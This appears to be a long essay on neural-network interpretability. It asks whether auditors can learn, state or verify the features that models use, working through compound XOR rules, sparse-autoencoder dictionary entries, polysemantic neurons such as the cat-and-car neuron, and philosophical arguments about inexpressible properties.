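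The form of the rule can also affect how easily people learn a feature. In Biederman and Shiffrar's example, anyone can tell NATO tanks from Warsaw Pact tanks in a set of seven drawings after reading one rule, that a turret with a completely rounded rear belongs to a Warsaw Pact tank. They contrast this with rules that combine two independent properties, such as "six wheels on the ground and a curved hatch cover", which earlier research had found extraordinarily hard to learn. Someone who fails to learn such a rule from examples may still be able to apply it after reading it.

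An auditor who reports that people failed to learn a feature should therefore say how long they practised, whether they got feedback and how large an improvement the test could have detected, as well as who took part and when. It is useful to know that nobody learned the feature from 50 examples, but the claim that nobody can learn it would need much more evidence.

### The same feature or a stand-in?

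A person who predicts the feature successfully may have learned only something that goes along with it. Suppose a worker at the packing plant agrees with the classifier about the look of the skin on 900 of 1,000 new apples. The worker may have learned the feature but make a mistake on one apple in ten. Or the worker may be judging the colour of the stalk, without mistakes, and the colour matches the feature on 900 apples. The total score is the same in both cases. But on the 100 apples where colour and feature disagree, a worker who had learned the feature would get about 90 right, and one who judged by colour would get none.

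Before instruction, most novices judging the sex of chicks took a prominent bead as the sign of a male. Bead size is related to sex, which is probably why they did better than chance, but they tended to misjudge males with small beads and females with large, hollow ones. The instruction sheet taught them to judge by shape instead. Pictures in which size and shape suggest different sexes show which cue a person is using, but a random selection of common types might contain few such pictures.

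To choose such cases, the auditor has to suspect a particular stand-in. If the auditor doesn't suspect one, comparing mistakes can help, as it did in the chick study. A person and a model that rely on the same feature should tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Shared mistakes are not conclusive evidence, because some pictures are hard for everyone. That is unlikely to explain the correlation of 0.82 in the chick study, since the correlation for the same pictures was only 0.21 before instruction.

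In the retina study, Delavari and colleagues got the idea for the five signs from pictures of what the network responded to, but they confirmed that the signs are real differences between the sexes by measuring men's and women's eyes. It is still unclear whether the network uses them. An auditor could test this by editing a photograph to add vessel branches or darken the area around the optic disc, and then checking whether the network's answer changed.

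The grandmasters may have learned another kind of stand-in, a habit of rejecting the first natural move that came to mind. This habit could improve their results if AlphaZero's solutions were often quiet, unnatural-looking moves. A fair test would include positions where the natural move was best and puzzles based on concepts the player had not studied. A player who had learned a specific concept should improve most on puzzles that involve it.

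Whether people need to learn the feature the model uses, or only a stand-in that usually occurs with it, depends on their purpose. A doctor who learns a reliable sign of disease from a model can use it even if the model relies on something else. An auditor needs to know what the model will do in unfamiliar conditions, where a stand-in is most likely to fail.

Someone who perfectly predicts a model's verdicts has learned which cases the model groups together, but has not identified a unique direction inside the model, because more than one direction may group the cases that way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied directions that researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour, deriving them for 36 kinds of behaviour with seven styles of prompt. Different styles produced clearly different directions for the same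 behaviour, but the directions worked about equally well.

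## When is a strange feature only a combination of familiar concepts?

The packing plant's rule about the stalk, the sticker and the shadow is easy to apply once somebody has stated it. The hard part of auditing a compound feature like this one is working out the rule, and sometimes stating it briefly enough to use.

### Building a rule from parts

Three operations are enough to state any rule about yes/no concepts. AND requires both parts to hold, OR requires at least one, and NOT swaps yes and no. An exception combines AND with NOT. For example, "the stalk leans left, except on apples with a sticker" means the stalk leans left AND there is NOT a sticker.

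Many such rules make the classifier's output correlate with each of their component concepts. Suppose half of all apples have a left-leaning stalk and, independently, half have lost their sticker. If the classifier marks down only apples with both properties, it marks down half of the left-leaning ones and none of the others. If it marks down apples with either property, it marks down all the left-leaning ones and half of the others. An auditor who checked only the stalk would see a gap of 50 percentage points in both cases.

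The "exclusive or", written XOR, leaves no such trace. It holds when exactly one of two concepts is present. If the classifier followed this rule on 1,000 apples, the results would be:

| | Sticker missing | Sticker present |
|---|---|---|
| Stalk leans left | 250 passed | 250 marked down |
| Stalk does not lean left | 250 marked down | 250 passed |

The classifier marks down 250 of the 500 apples whose stalks lean left and 250 of the 500 others, so the stalk's direction seems irrelevant. The sticker seems irrelevant for the same reason. But the stalk's direction and the sticker together predict every one of the classifier's outputs.

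To see this in symbols, let a, b and y stand for the stalk, the sticker and the verdict, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. The rule is then y = −ab, and

E[a · y] = −E[a²b] = −E[b] = 0

because a² is always 1 and b is +1 as often as −1. The same holds for b. The product ab, however, has a correlation of −1 with the verdict. An auditor who scores concepts one at a time will therefore find nothing, even with unlimited data and a perfect list of concepts.

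The exact zero depends on the even split. If only 5% of apples had lost their sticker, the classifier would agree with "the stalk leans left" on 95% of apples, so the auditor would probably report a stalk feature with a little noise. But the disagreements would all be on apples without a sticker, where the classifier does the opposite of what a stalk feature would do. The sticker's correlation with the verdict would still be zero, so nothing would draw the auditor's attention to it.

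Rules of this type can involve more concepts. Suppose three concepts are each present in half of the apples, independently of one another. If the classifier marks an apple down when an odd number of them are present, no single concept or pair of concepts helps to predict the verdict.

### The size of the search

An auditor could try every combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly with their size. A list of 1,000 concepts contains 499,500 pairs, 166,167,000 triples and about 41 billion sets of four. If each test took a millisecond, the pairs would take eight minutes, the triples 46 hours and the sets of four about 16 months.

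Five concepts that can each be present or absent form 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A rule can give either verdict for each combination, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. The auditor can find the one that fits best without testing each rule, by sorting the photographs into 32 groups, one for each combination, and recording the most common verdict in each. This works if every group contains enough photographs.

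A search this large will also find rules that fit by luck. Three concepts allow 2⁸ = 256 rules, which makes about 42 billion rules across all the triples. If the classifier's verdicts on 30 photographs were coin flips, any given rule would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of matching all of them. The auditor could expect more than 30 rules to match perfectly by chance. With 60 photographs, the expected number falls below one ten-millionth.

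### How long is too long?

Description length gives the auditor a way to compare statements. It is the number of bits, or yes/no answers, needed to pick out a rule from all the rules that a vocabulary allows. For an arbitrary rule about k concepts from a list of 1,000, the length is

L = log₂(number of ways to choose k concepts from 1,000) + 2ᵏ

where the second term gives the verdict for each combination.

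| Concepts in the rule | Bits to name the concepts | Bits to give the verdicts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 35 |
| 5 | 43 | 32 | 75 |
| 10 | 78 | 1,024 | 1,102 |
| 20 | 138 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,714 |

This also explains the lucky matches. Stating a three-concept rule takes 35 bits, but listing the verdicts on 30 photographs takes only 30, so the rule is longer than the data it is supposed to explain.

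A rule with many concepts can still be short if it has a pattern. "At least 12 of these 20 things are present" takes about 142 bits instead of a million. An auditor can also shorten a statement by allowing errors and adding the bits needed to identify them. Listing the verdicts on 1,000 photographs takes 1,000 bits. A three-concept rule that gets 50 of them wrong takes about 35 bits, plus 282 to identify the 50, or 317 in total. A five-concept rule with 10 errors takes about 75 + 78 = 153 bits, so the two extra concepts are worth including.

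Short statements are not always easy to apply. "An odd number of these 20 things are present" is about as short as the rule with the threshold of 12, but one misjudged concept reverses the answer. If a worker judges each concept correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, the worker's accuracy on an odd-number rule with k concepts is

(1 + 0.9ᵏ) / 2

Accuracy is 86% for three concepts and 56% for twenty, which is barely better than guessing. An auditor might set a length limit beyond which a compound feature counts as inexpressible in the weak sense. The auditor should therefore check that limit by having people use statements of about that length.

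### Programs that look for the statement

Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas automated the search in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020). They started with pictures in which people had labelled objects, colours and other concepts, and looked for a combination that covered the same parts of the pictures as a neuron's activity. They scored each combination by its overlap with the neuron:

overlap = area covered by both / area covered by either

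The program first scored single concepts, kept the best few, combined each with another concept using AND, OR or AND NOT, and repeated the process. For one neuron, it found "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which is more precise than "water" and would be hard to guess.

Building compound rules from the best single concepts saves a lot of time, but it can miss an XOR rule, where the neuron fires for either of two concepts but not both. If the concepts are independent and each is present in half the inputs, each concept in the rule has an overlap of one third with the neuron, and so does every unrelated concept. If the program kept ten of 1,000 such concepts, it would have only a 2% chance of keeping at least one of the right two.

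A more recent approach looks for combinations of the model's units, where a unit is a single neuron or a single entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat both a human concept and a unit as sets of inputs, so interpreting a unit means finding which sets match. Often no single unit matches a concept but several do together. In one test on photographs, the best single dictionary entry for the tench, a fish, had an F1 score of 0.446, and requiring five entries to be active at once raised the score to 0.768. F1 combines the share of tench cases detected with the share of detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

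They also prove that several entries, each with a fixed cut-off, can together isolate a concept only if no outside case lies between the concept's own cases. XOR meets this condition. If each of two concepts counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, their sum is 1 when exactly one is present, and 0 or 2 otherwise. Separating 1 from both 0 and 2 takes two cut-offs, such as 0.5 and 1.5. The first entry then means "at least one" and the second means "not both". An auditor who read either entry alone would miss the XOR rule.

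Combining readable entries doesn't always give a readable result. Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs of dictionary entries from a language model that were active together far more often than chance, and had another language model write a rule for the words on which both were active. The rule fitted well, with an F1 above 0.7, for 31% of the pairs. In one pair, one entry responded to forms of "add" and the other to verbs of arranging and sorting, and their overlap consisted of verbs for adding, inserting, removing or deleting (F1 0.94). Six overlaps had no describable pattern. For combinations of the form "this entry but not that one", the rule fitted well in only 1% to 4% of cases. These figures are lower limits on what people could describe, because the second model may have missed some good rules.

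### Dictionary entries that almost match a letter

Spelling is a good test of how closely a dictionary entry matches a human concept, because nobody disputes which words begin with "b". Zhang and colleagues took 36 sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and tested them on about 169,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). For each letter and autoencoder, they looked for entries active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter, and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall.

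This gave 936 pairs of letter and autoencoder, and the entry closely matched the letter in only 5% of them. In 55%, the entry was active on nearly all of the tokens that start with the letter (a median of 97%), but its total number of active tokens was a median of 2.7 times the number that start with the letter. For an entry with both median values, only about 36% of the active tokens would start with the letter, so an auditor's label such as "starts with b" would be wrong for most of them.

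The extra tokens followed a pattern. The entry for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and most of the letter entries favoured tokens with the letter in second place. The entries seem to represent something like "the letter near the start". Zhang and colleagues tried to make this exact with "among the first two letters", "among the first three letters", "anywhere in the word" and a rule written by a language model, but none of these had a typical F1 above 0.65. These features are therefore close to a familiar compound but do not match any of the compounds tried so far.

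The usual test of a description can hide the mismatch. A rule for the "b" entry scored 0.93 on a sample of new tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. To see how this can happen, suppose an entry is active on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens, and a rule accepts 90% of those and 5% of the rest. In a sample where half the tokens activate the entry, 95% of the tokens the rule accepts are correct. On the whole vocabulary, the rule accepts 900 correct tokens and 4,950 wrong ones, so only 15% are correct.

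Some apparent exceptions come from the autoencoder. In one autoencoder, the entry for "s" was inactive on 682 test tokens that start with "s", and on 306 of these an entry for "st" was active instead. This autoencoder allowed about 40 entries to be active on each token, and in autoencoders of this type the missing entry usually had a positive score that was too low to be included. An auditor might describe the first entry as "s near the start, except in many words with st", but the limit would then have produced that exception, which need not exist in the language model itself.

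### Coffee and coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes a similar problem with meanings. The study repeated Anthropic's main dictionary experiments on the open model Llama 3.1, and its title refers to a coffee feature that also activates on coffins. An auditor who used that feature to find passages about coffee would also get passages about coffins.

One possible explanation is that "coffee" and "coffin" share their first four letters. An auditor could test this with "espresso", which is related to coffee but spelt differently, and "coffer", which is spelt similarly but unrelated. If the feature is active on both, "about coffee OR begins with coff" may be a good description. If it is active on "coffer" but not on "espresso", the feature probably concerns spelling, and the label "coffee" is wrong. If it is active only on "espresso", the spelling explanation fails and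 the auditor needs another one.

The study sets two conditions for calling an entry interpretable. The entry has to activate reliably when a concept is in the input, and changing the entry has to change the same concept in the output. Automatic descriptions are usually based only on the first condition. The study found that the effect of changing an entry depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context, and that entries on similar themes were hard to tell apart.

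### One feature or several jobs?

The rule "about coffee OR begins with coff" fits two different situations, so the statement test cannot distinguish between them. The entry might respond to something the two groups share, which the rest of the model uses in the same way for both. Or the entry might be what researchers call polysemantic, meaning that it does several unrelated jobs, in this case two, and the rest of the model uses other units to determine which one applies.

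The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers long regarded it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts into one neuron, as Elhage and colleagues' theory of overlapping features would predict. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had co-written the paper that made the neuron famous, withdrew that interpretation in favor of one in which the neuron detects V shapes. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons have one understandable job, and that researchers had missed this because of poor tools and flaws in early networks.

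New cases can help decide between the two readings. A neuron that detected cats and cars separately would not be expected to respond to other pointed things. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that this neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it, which is good evidence for a shared property. But the same article reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the common element, so "V shape" may be only part of the rule. An auditor could check whether a plain drawing of a V activates the neuron as strongly as a cat does.

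Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Each neuron has two poles because Cammarata counts strong positive and strong negative activity separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI judged only 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, but thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable. A closer comparison is within GPT-2 XL, where Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

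All these figures depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as one concept that grew branches. But "iy" is linked to "diy" by spelling, while "do it yourself" is linked to it by meaning, and the two have nothing else obvious in common. The history explains why they share a neuron, but an auditor predicting when it will be active still needs an OR with three parts. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads research on model internals at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

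*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, avoids part of this disagreement by looking at what a neuron contributes to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model was active both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to have two unrelated roles if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it made the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description of when the neuron was active did not mention the name.

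The 1% figure therefore does not contradict higher estimates based on what makes neurons active, because they measure different things. An auditor needs both halves of the OR rule to know when a neuron will be active but, at least in these two cases, needs only "adds John" to know how the neuron affects the answer.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, traced both what activates each neuron and what later parts of the model do with it. In a larger Qwen model, most neurons had only one role or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were polysemantic. For example, a neuron for Colorado was occasionally used for tornadoes. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used them to distinguish passages where a neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text contains few near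 misses, so this test is easier than one that includes the neuron's equivalents of "getBean" and "coffins".

A neuron can also seem to do several jobs because the auditor is measuring along the wrong direction, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. In the two-neuron layer described earlier, the furriness direction gave the neurons weights of 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose a second direction, with weights of 0.8 and −0.6, measured how metallic something looks. The rabbit, at (3, 4), would score 5 for fur and 0 for metal, and the kettle, at (4, −3), would score 0 for fur and 5 for metal. The first neuron would be active for both objects, even though the two features do not interfere.

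Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, compound features would remain. Nanda worries that understanding each neuron will not guarantee a complete understanding of the model, since a harmless neuron for pointed objects might be part of a dangerous plan when active together with one for socks. The XOR example shows that this is possible in principle. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which make about 47 billion pairs. The results from overlapping dictionary entries suggest that many combinations would be hard to describe even when their parts are not.

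### Simple in which vocabulary?

Whether the cat-and-car neuron represents one concept or several depends partly on the words available to describe it. If "V shape" is on a list of 1,000 concepts, naming it takes about 10 bits. If the list contains only objects, the auditor needs a description like "cat face OR car front OR pool-table corner OR train nose", which takes at least 35 bits and misses any pointed object it doesn't name. Cammarata recommends trying to describe a neuron without using groups of nouns.

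Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to green things before a certain date and blue things after it, takes this dependence to its limit. For things that are either green or blue, grue is an XOR rule:

grue = green XOR after the date

But the equation also works the other way round:

green = grue XOR after the date

The two statements are equally long. Description length cannot show which colour word is really simpler, because it depends on the vocabulary we choose.

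Goodman was mainly interested in what past observations can support. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they make different predictions about emeralds examined later. An auditor can face the same problem. Suppose the packing plant changes its lamps in June and every test photograph dates from before the change. "Red" and "red under the old lamps or yellow under the new ones" then fit the classifier's results equally well. Preferring the shorter description is reasonable, but testing it requires photographs taken under the new lamps.

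The choice of vocabulary matters less when there are many features to describe. If a compound takes 35 bits to state, an auditor can state it once and give it a new name that takes about 10 bits per use. Using the name once takes 45 bits in total, more than stating the compound directly, but using it 20 times takes 235 bits instead of 700. In general, a description that is short in one vocabulary is also fairly short in another, apart from the definitions needed to translate the terms, which are stated only once. Those definitions can be long when the vocabulary is a model's own.

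Auditors of language models have at least two such vocabularies, neurons and dictionary entries. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as dictionary entries, so sparsity gives no clear reason to prefer either. But in Claude 3 Sonnet the two had almost no meanings in common. A single neuron may therefore be a combination of many dictionary entries, and vice versa.

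Human concepts can also be compounds, depending on the vocabulary used to describe them. Zhang and colleagues describe polysemanticity as relative to the human vocabulary, and their results show how poorly that vocabulary fits a dictionary. They matched 1,628 human concepts, mostly about spelling, to dictionary entries and then tried to recover each concept from its entry. This worked for 0.3% of them. For someone who started from the dictionary's entries, "begins with b" would usually be a compound feature. So would "begins with a capital letter and follows a space", which matched no single entry and at best matched the overlap of two.

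## Can a feature be inexpressible in principle?

Some of a model's features may take very long statements in English, but a long statement is still a statement. Whether a feature could have none at all depends on what "inexpressible" means, because people use the word for at least four claims:

1. No finite description of the feature exists in any language.
2. Finite descriptions exist, but none is short enough for a person to use.
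3. Every description relies on some concept that people do not have and could not acquire.
4. People can state and apply a description, but it does not convey what it is like to have the concept.

Some facts are too long for anyone to state in full. Hofweber (2016), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, gives the example of the distances between every pair of sand grains on Earth. With about 10²⁴ grains, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ distances. Each is easy to state, but someone who had read out one per second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one part in 10³⁰ of the list. Hofweber calls such facts "de facto ineffable" and reserves "completely ineffable" for facts that people could not think or state even with unlimited time and memory.

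Hofweber also sets aside remarks such as "Words are not enough to say how glad I am to see you". The speaker is extremely glad, and words can say so, but they do not make the listener feel the same way. This is a limit on the effects of language rather than on what it can describe.

A fact may also be unknowable without being inexpressible. Nobody will ever find out whether the number of sand grains on Earth was odd or even on 18 February 1923, but both answers are easy to state. Similarly, an auditor could state the right rule for a feature but have no way to confirm it.

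### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues support their case for xeno-representations with a counting argument. They treat a property as the set of internal states in which it is present. A description is a finite string of symbols. We can put all such strings in one numbered list, starting with those of one symbol, then two, and so on. Mathematicians call a collection countable if it can be listed this way.

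If a layer could be in infinitely many states, its properties would not fit in such a list. Suppose someone claims to have listed them all, and suppose the top corner of the list looks like this:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | Present | Absent | Present |
| Property 2 | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Property 3 | Absent | Present | Present |

The diagonal entries are present, absent, present, and reversing each one gives absent, present, absent. Continuing this way down the whole list defines a property that differs from property 1 at state 1, from property 2 at state 2, and from every other listed property at the state with the same number. This property is therefore not on the list. The same procedure works on any list, so some properties have no finite description. Georg Cantor proved the general theorem in the nineteenth century.

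The instruction "reverse the diagonal" picks out the missing property only once somebody has settled what every description on the list means, so it doesn't describe that property on its own, although it seems to. *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions* (Hofweber 2005) examines this kind of argument applied to whole languages. If speakers of a language can't state which of its phrases apply to what, they can't express the reversed property. English speakers can state this, but they then face a paradox, because the phrase "does not apply to itself" applies to itself if and only if it doesn't. Hofweber concludes that diagonal arguments reveal paradoxes that everyone has to deal with, not limits on what English can express.

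The counting argument still holds despite this objection, because the list would be incomplete even with the reversed property and a million others like it added. But some properties are missing for a trivial reason. "Furriness score above t" defines a different property for each threshold t, and there are more possible thresholds than finite names for them. This would hardly matter to an auditor, who could use the same wording every time and get close enough to any threshold with a ten-digit decimal. Hofweber makes a similar point about the property of being larger than a given number. Most numbers have no name, but if someone could point to one, "larger than this" would express the property.

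### What fits in a computer

Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that the argument in this form applies only to an idealised network. Real networks store each number with limited precision. A layer of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, so it can be in 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different states, an enormous but finite number. Every property of these states therefore has a finite description, such as a table that marks each state yes or no.

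The features a model computes have much shorter descriptions than that. The weights and the program determine which internal state each input produces, and a direction and a threshold determine whether the feature is present. For a model with eight billion weights at 16 bits each, the weights take up 16 gigabytes and the direction adds 8 kilobytes. The program and the hardware's rounding rules add a little more. A curved feature would need a more complicated description than a direction, but still a finite one. The claim that no finite description exists is therefore false for every feature a real model computes.

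The question of length remains, and there is a finite version of the counting argument that addresses it. Suppose a layer can be in only 10,000 states. A property is present or absent in each of them, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ properties. The number of descriptions of up to 1,000 bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰¹ − 1

Even if every description picked out a different property, the share of properties with a description of this length would be less than

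2¹⁰⁰¹ / 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁹⁹⁹

As a decimal, that is a point followed by 2,708 zeros before the first other digit.

Allowing mistakes does not help much. If a description only has to be correct for 90% of the states, it covers every property that differs from it in at most 1,000 states, and there are fewer than 2⁴⁶⁹⁰ of those. All the descriptions together would then cover less than 2⁻⁴³⁰⁹ of the properties.

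These numbers are correct, but we can't infer from them which features a trained model uses. Most possible 300-page books are gibberish, but it doesn't follow that most books in a library are. Likewise, nearly all of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ properties are as patternless as a record of 10,000 coin flips, where knowing the first 9,000 doesn't help in guessing the rest. But training is meant to produce features that carry over from the examples to new cases, and a feature can do this only if it has some pattern.

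The count limits networks as much as people. Networks that fit in 1,000 bits can together compute at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the properties, so they miss almost all of them too. Coining words and teaching them by example doesn't avoid the limit, because examples can teach only so many different rules. A worker at the packing plant who practises on 300 apples gets 300 yes-or-no answers, which could lead to at most 2³⁰⁰ different rules.

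Networks have room for longer descriptions than people do. A page of 3,000 characters takes up about 24,000 bits in ordinary storage, and the model with eight billion weights has more than five million times as many, so it can hold features that take more than a page to describe. If it divided its weights evenly among ten million features, each would get 12,800 bits, or about half a page. But features share weights, and a feature in a late layer can depend on nearly everything before it, so its full description may be far longer. Whether anyone can shorten that description depends on how many of the earlier features already have names.

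Pierucci and colleagues accept that the number of features needing a long description cannot be calculated from storage arithmetic. They treat the relation between the describable properties and the ones a model uses as a question for experiment.

### Could the concepts be out of reach?

A 16-gigabyte description of a feature uses only familiar concepts, as does the arithmetic of the packing plant's classifier. Taken literally, this also refutes the claim that every description needs a concept people could not acquire. Defenders would answer that the arithmetic determines when the feature is present but doesn't explain what the feature is about. The dispute is over whether such a description expresses the feature or only picks it out.

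The philosopher John Searle held that "whatever can be meant, can be said". *Can We Say What We Mean?* (Navarro-Reyes, 2009) explains that Searle meant this only in principle. A speaker, or even the speaker's whole language, may lack the right words, but people can always extend a language. The remedy quoted in an online review of Searle's book *Speech Acts* is to introduce new terms, which is close to what Hewitt and colleagues later proposed for machine concepts.

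Navarro-Reyes also sets out an argument for the principle. Anyone who claimed that a particular content was inexpressible would have to indicate which content they meant, and would apparently express it by doing so. But Navarro-Reyes notes that a principle that is true by definition is only as good as the definitions. And the argument rules out giving an example of an inexpressible content without showing that there are none.

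Hofweber, citing the philosopher Thomas Nagel, gives an argument that doesn't require an example of a fact people cannot represent. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is, but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. There could be creatures that stand to people as people stand to honeybees, and those creatures could list facts that people cannot represent. People could not list any of these facts themselves, so if the argument is right, we should expect to have no examples. Hofweber adds that human minds evolved to deal with stable, medium-sized objects, so it would be a surprising coincidence if they could represent everything.

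The analogy is weaker for neural networks than for imagined creatures. A person with enough paper could carry out every step that a network performs, whereas a bee can't follow written instructions at all. For a network with eight billion weights, working through every weight once would take about 2,500 years at one multiplication every ten seconds, and the result would match the computer's. People can therefore track any distinction that the network draws, given enough time or a computer, though they might still have no idea what the distinction is about.

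Searle's principle doesn't close that gap. It concerns what a speaker means, and according to Navarro-Reyes, Searle thought that marks and sounds have meaning only because of the minds that use them. On that view, a direction in a network may mean nothing, so there may be nothing to express. If it does mean something, the principle implies that some possible expression would capture it, but not that people could understand the expression.

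Hofweber proposes a test for whether a concept is truly out of people's reach. Suppose an alien has the concept and also speaks fluent English. If the alien could convey it to people with enough effort, they only needed help. Much of what seems inexpressible turns out to be within reach by this test. The alien could give people a name for a distant object they had never encountered, and they could then talk about it, much as they talk about Socrates. The alien could even give them a predicate, such as "is wallereanesfsa", which they could use to represent a property without understanding it.

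Auditors do something similar when they write "entry 4,017 is active". The sentence may be true, and other auditors can check it, but that alone doesn't seem enough to make the feature expressible. Hofweber has the same doubt about an extreme case in which the alien names every truth and people merely repeat that each one is true, which he calls too shallow a victory.

The alien might be unable to supply a missing form of sentence. "The ice melted because the sun came out" joins two complete statements with "because", and Hofweber doubts that a simple sentence about one thing and its property could express the same thought. Human thought may lack other forms of this kind, and a new name would not provide them. Nobody has shown that a network uses a form that human thought lacks. People can write down every operation a network's computation requires, so they could still state when a feature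 is present, even if a missing form limited what they understood about it.

Hofweber uses an analogy from arithmetic to explain why people might never notice such a limit. Adding, subtracting or multiplying whole numbers always gives another whole number. A being that knew only whole numbers and these operations would never come across ½, and would think no other numbers existed. Human concepts may be closed in a similar way. But if the being were given ½, it could reach 1½, 2½ and many others. An auditor who can read and change a network's internal states is like the being that has been given ½, because the auditor can find directions in the network that they would not have reached by combining human concepts.

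In the second half of the paper, Hofweber takes the opposite side. The arguments so far assume that facts exist independently of language, so language might fail to express some of them. On another view, which Hofweber calls internalism and thinks may well be correct, "everything can be expressed" is shorthand for a very long list: people can express that grass is green, that two is even, and so on through every sentence of the speaker's own language. Each item on the list is true, so everything can be expressed, and no alien could represent more facts than people can. But the sentences on the list can be any length, so internalism could be true even if every description of a particular feature were too long to use.

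Language change seems to be a problem for this view. Ancient Greek had no phrase for "tasting better than Diet Pepsi", and future languages will probably be able to express properties that English cannot. Hofweber replies that Ancient Greek already had the resources to express this property, since a speaker with a Diet Pepsi on the table could have said "tasting better than this". Physicists may have come to express "being a quark" in a similar way, by referring to the kind of thing that causes certain readings on an instrument, or else through a theory that defines the term. Schindler (2021), in *Deflationary Theories of Properties and Their Ontology*, argues that Hofweber's account of inexpressible properties still has a problem, and that rival theories of the same type can hardly avoid assuming that abstract objects exist.

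An auditor's equivalent of "tasting better than this" is "whatever makes this reading high". That phrase is enough to express a feature by Hofweber's generous standard, but it fails the statement test because a stranger who heard it could not sort new cases without the same instrument.

Donald Davidson denied that any language could be untranslatable into ours in principle. Hofweber summarises the argument as resting on Davidson's theory of meaning and implying that the idea of rival conceptual schemes is a mistake. If Davidson was right, people could acquire any concept a speaker of another language had. But a direction in a network is not a language, and people can study structure they cannot translate. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of sperm whales, whose calls vary in rhythm and tempo and combine in regular ways, although researchers do not know the purpose of much of this communication.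 Davidson's followers could accept all of this and still deny that the whales or the network have concepts.

Colin McGinn suggested that philosophers fail to make progress because of the limits of the human mind. Hofweber finds it unclear whether McGinn meant that people cannot represent the answers or that they cannot understand them. The difference matters for features too, because people could have an exact statement of a feature, including 16 gigabytes of weights, and still not understand why the model groups the feature's cases together. A long record of failure is weak evidence for a permanent limit, as the search for the chick-sexing cue showed.

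Some concepts may be hard to acquire but not impossible. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* imagines a modern physicist trying to explain electronics to people in the year 500. The physicist would struggle, even though the listeners would have the same kind of brains as today's physics students, who learn the subject in a few years. The essay predicts that AI systems will develop alien concepts mainly in theoretical subjects such as physics and mathematics. It argues that there may be no better way to recognise everyday things such as dogs than by the features people already use.

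### Knowing the rule without the experience

According to Pierucci and colleagues, Nagel argued that objective knowledge about an animal can still leave aspects of its experience beyond human imagination. His best-known example is the bat. A complete theory of echolocation would let people predict which moths a bat can detect, but they would not know what it is like to detect a moth that way. Pierucci and colleagues use the bat only as an analogy, because their argument is about what a model represents, not what it experiences.

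A similar gap can occur between people. Suppose a worker at the packing plant cannot tell red from green but has a meter that measures reflected light. Using the meter, the worker sorts the apples by colour exactly as everyone else does, and can state the rule in wavelengths. The worker lacks the experience of seeing red, but an auditor asking which apples the classifier rejects would get the same answer from any of the workers. The fourth claim could therefore be true of every feature in a model without making any of them harder to audit.

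In practice, the worker with the meter is slower than people who can see the colour, because they notice it without trying and the worker has to decide to measure it.

### Halfway between love and a theorem

Pierucci and colleagues suggest several places where features beyond human concepts might turn up. None of their examples comes from an experiment. The most striking is a point halfway between two concepts that people never place on one scale, such as love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which roughly states that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Between love and hate, people can name affection, ambivalence and dislike. They have no names for what lies between love and the theorem, but a network's geometry contains a midpoint all the same. If z₁ and z₂ are the internal states for the two concepts, the points between them are

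z(α) = (1 − α)z₁ + αz₂

for α between 0 and 1, with the midpoint at α = ½.

A midpoint between two states is easy to calculate but may not represent anything new. In the layer with two neurons, the rabbit produced the state (3, 4) and the kettle (4, −3). Their midpoint, (3.5, 0.5), scores 2.5 for fur and 2.5 for metal, so "half as furry as the rabbit and half as metallic as the kettle" describes it completely. The combination may seem odd, but it is a compound of two familiar features.

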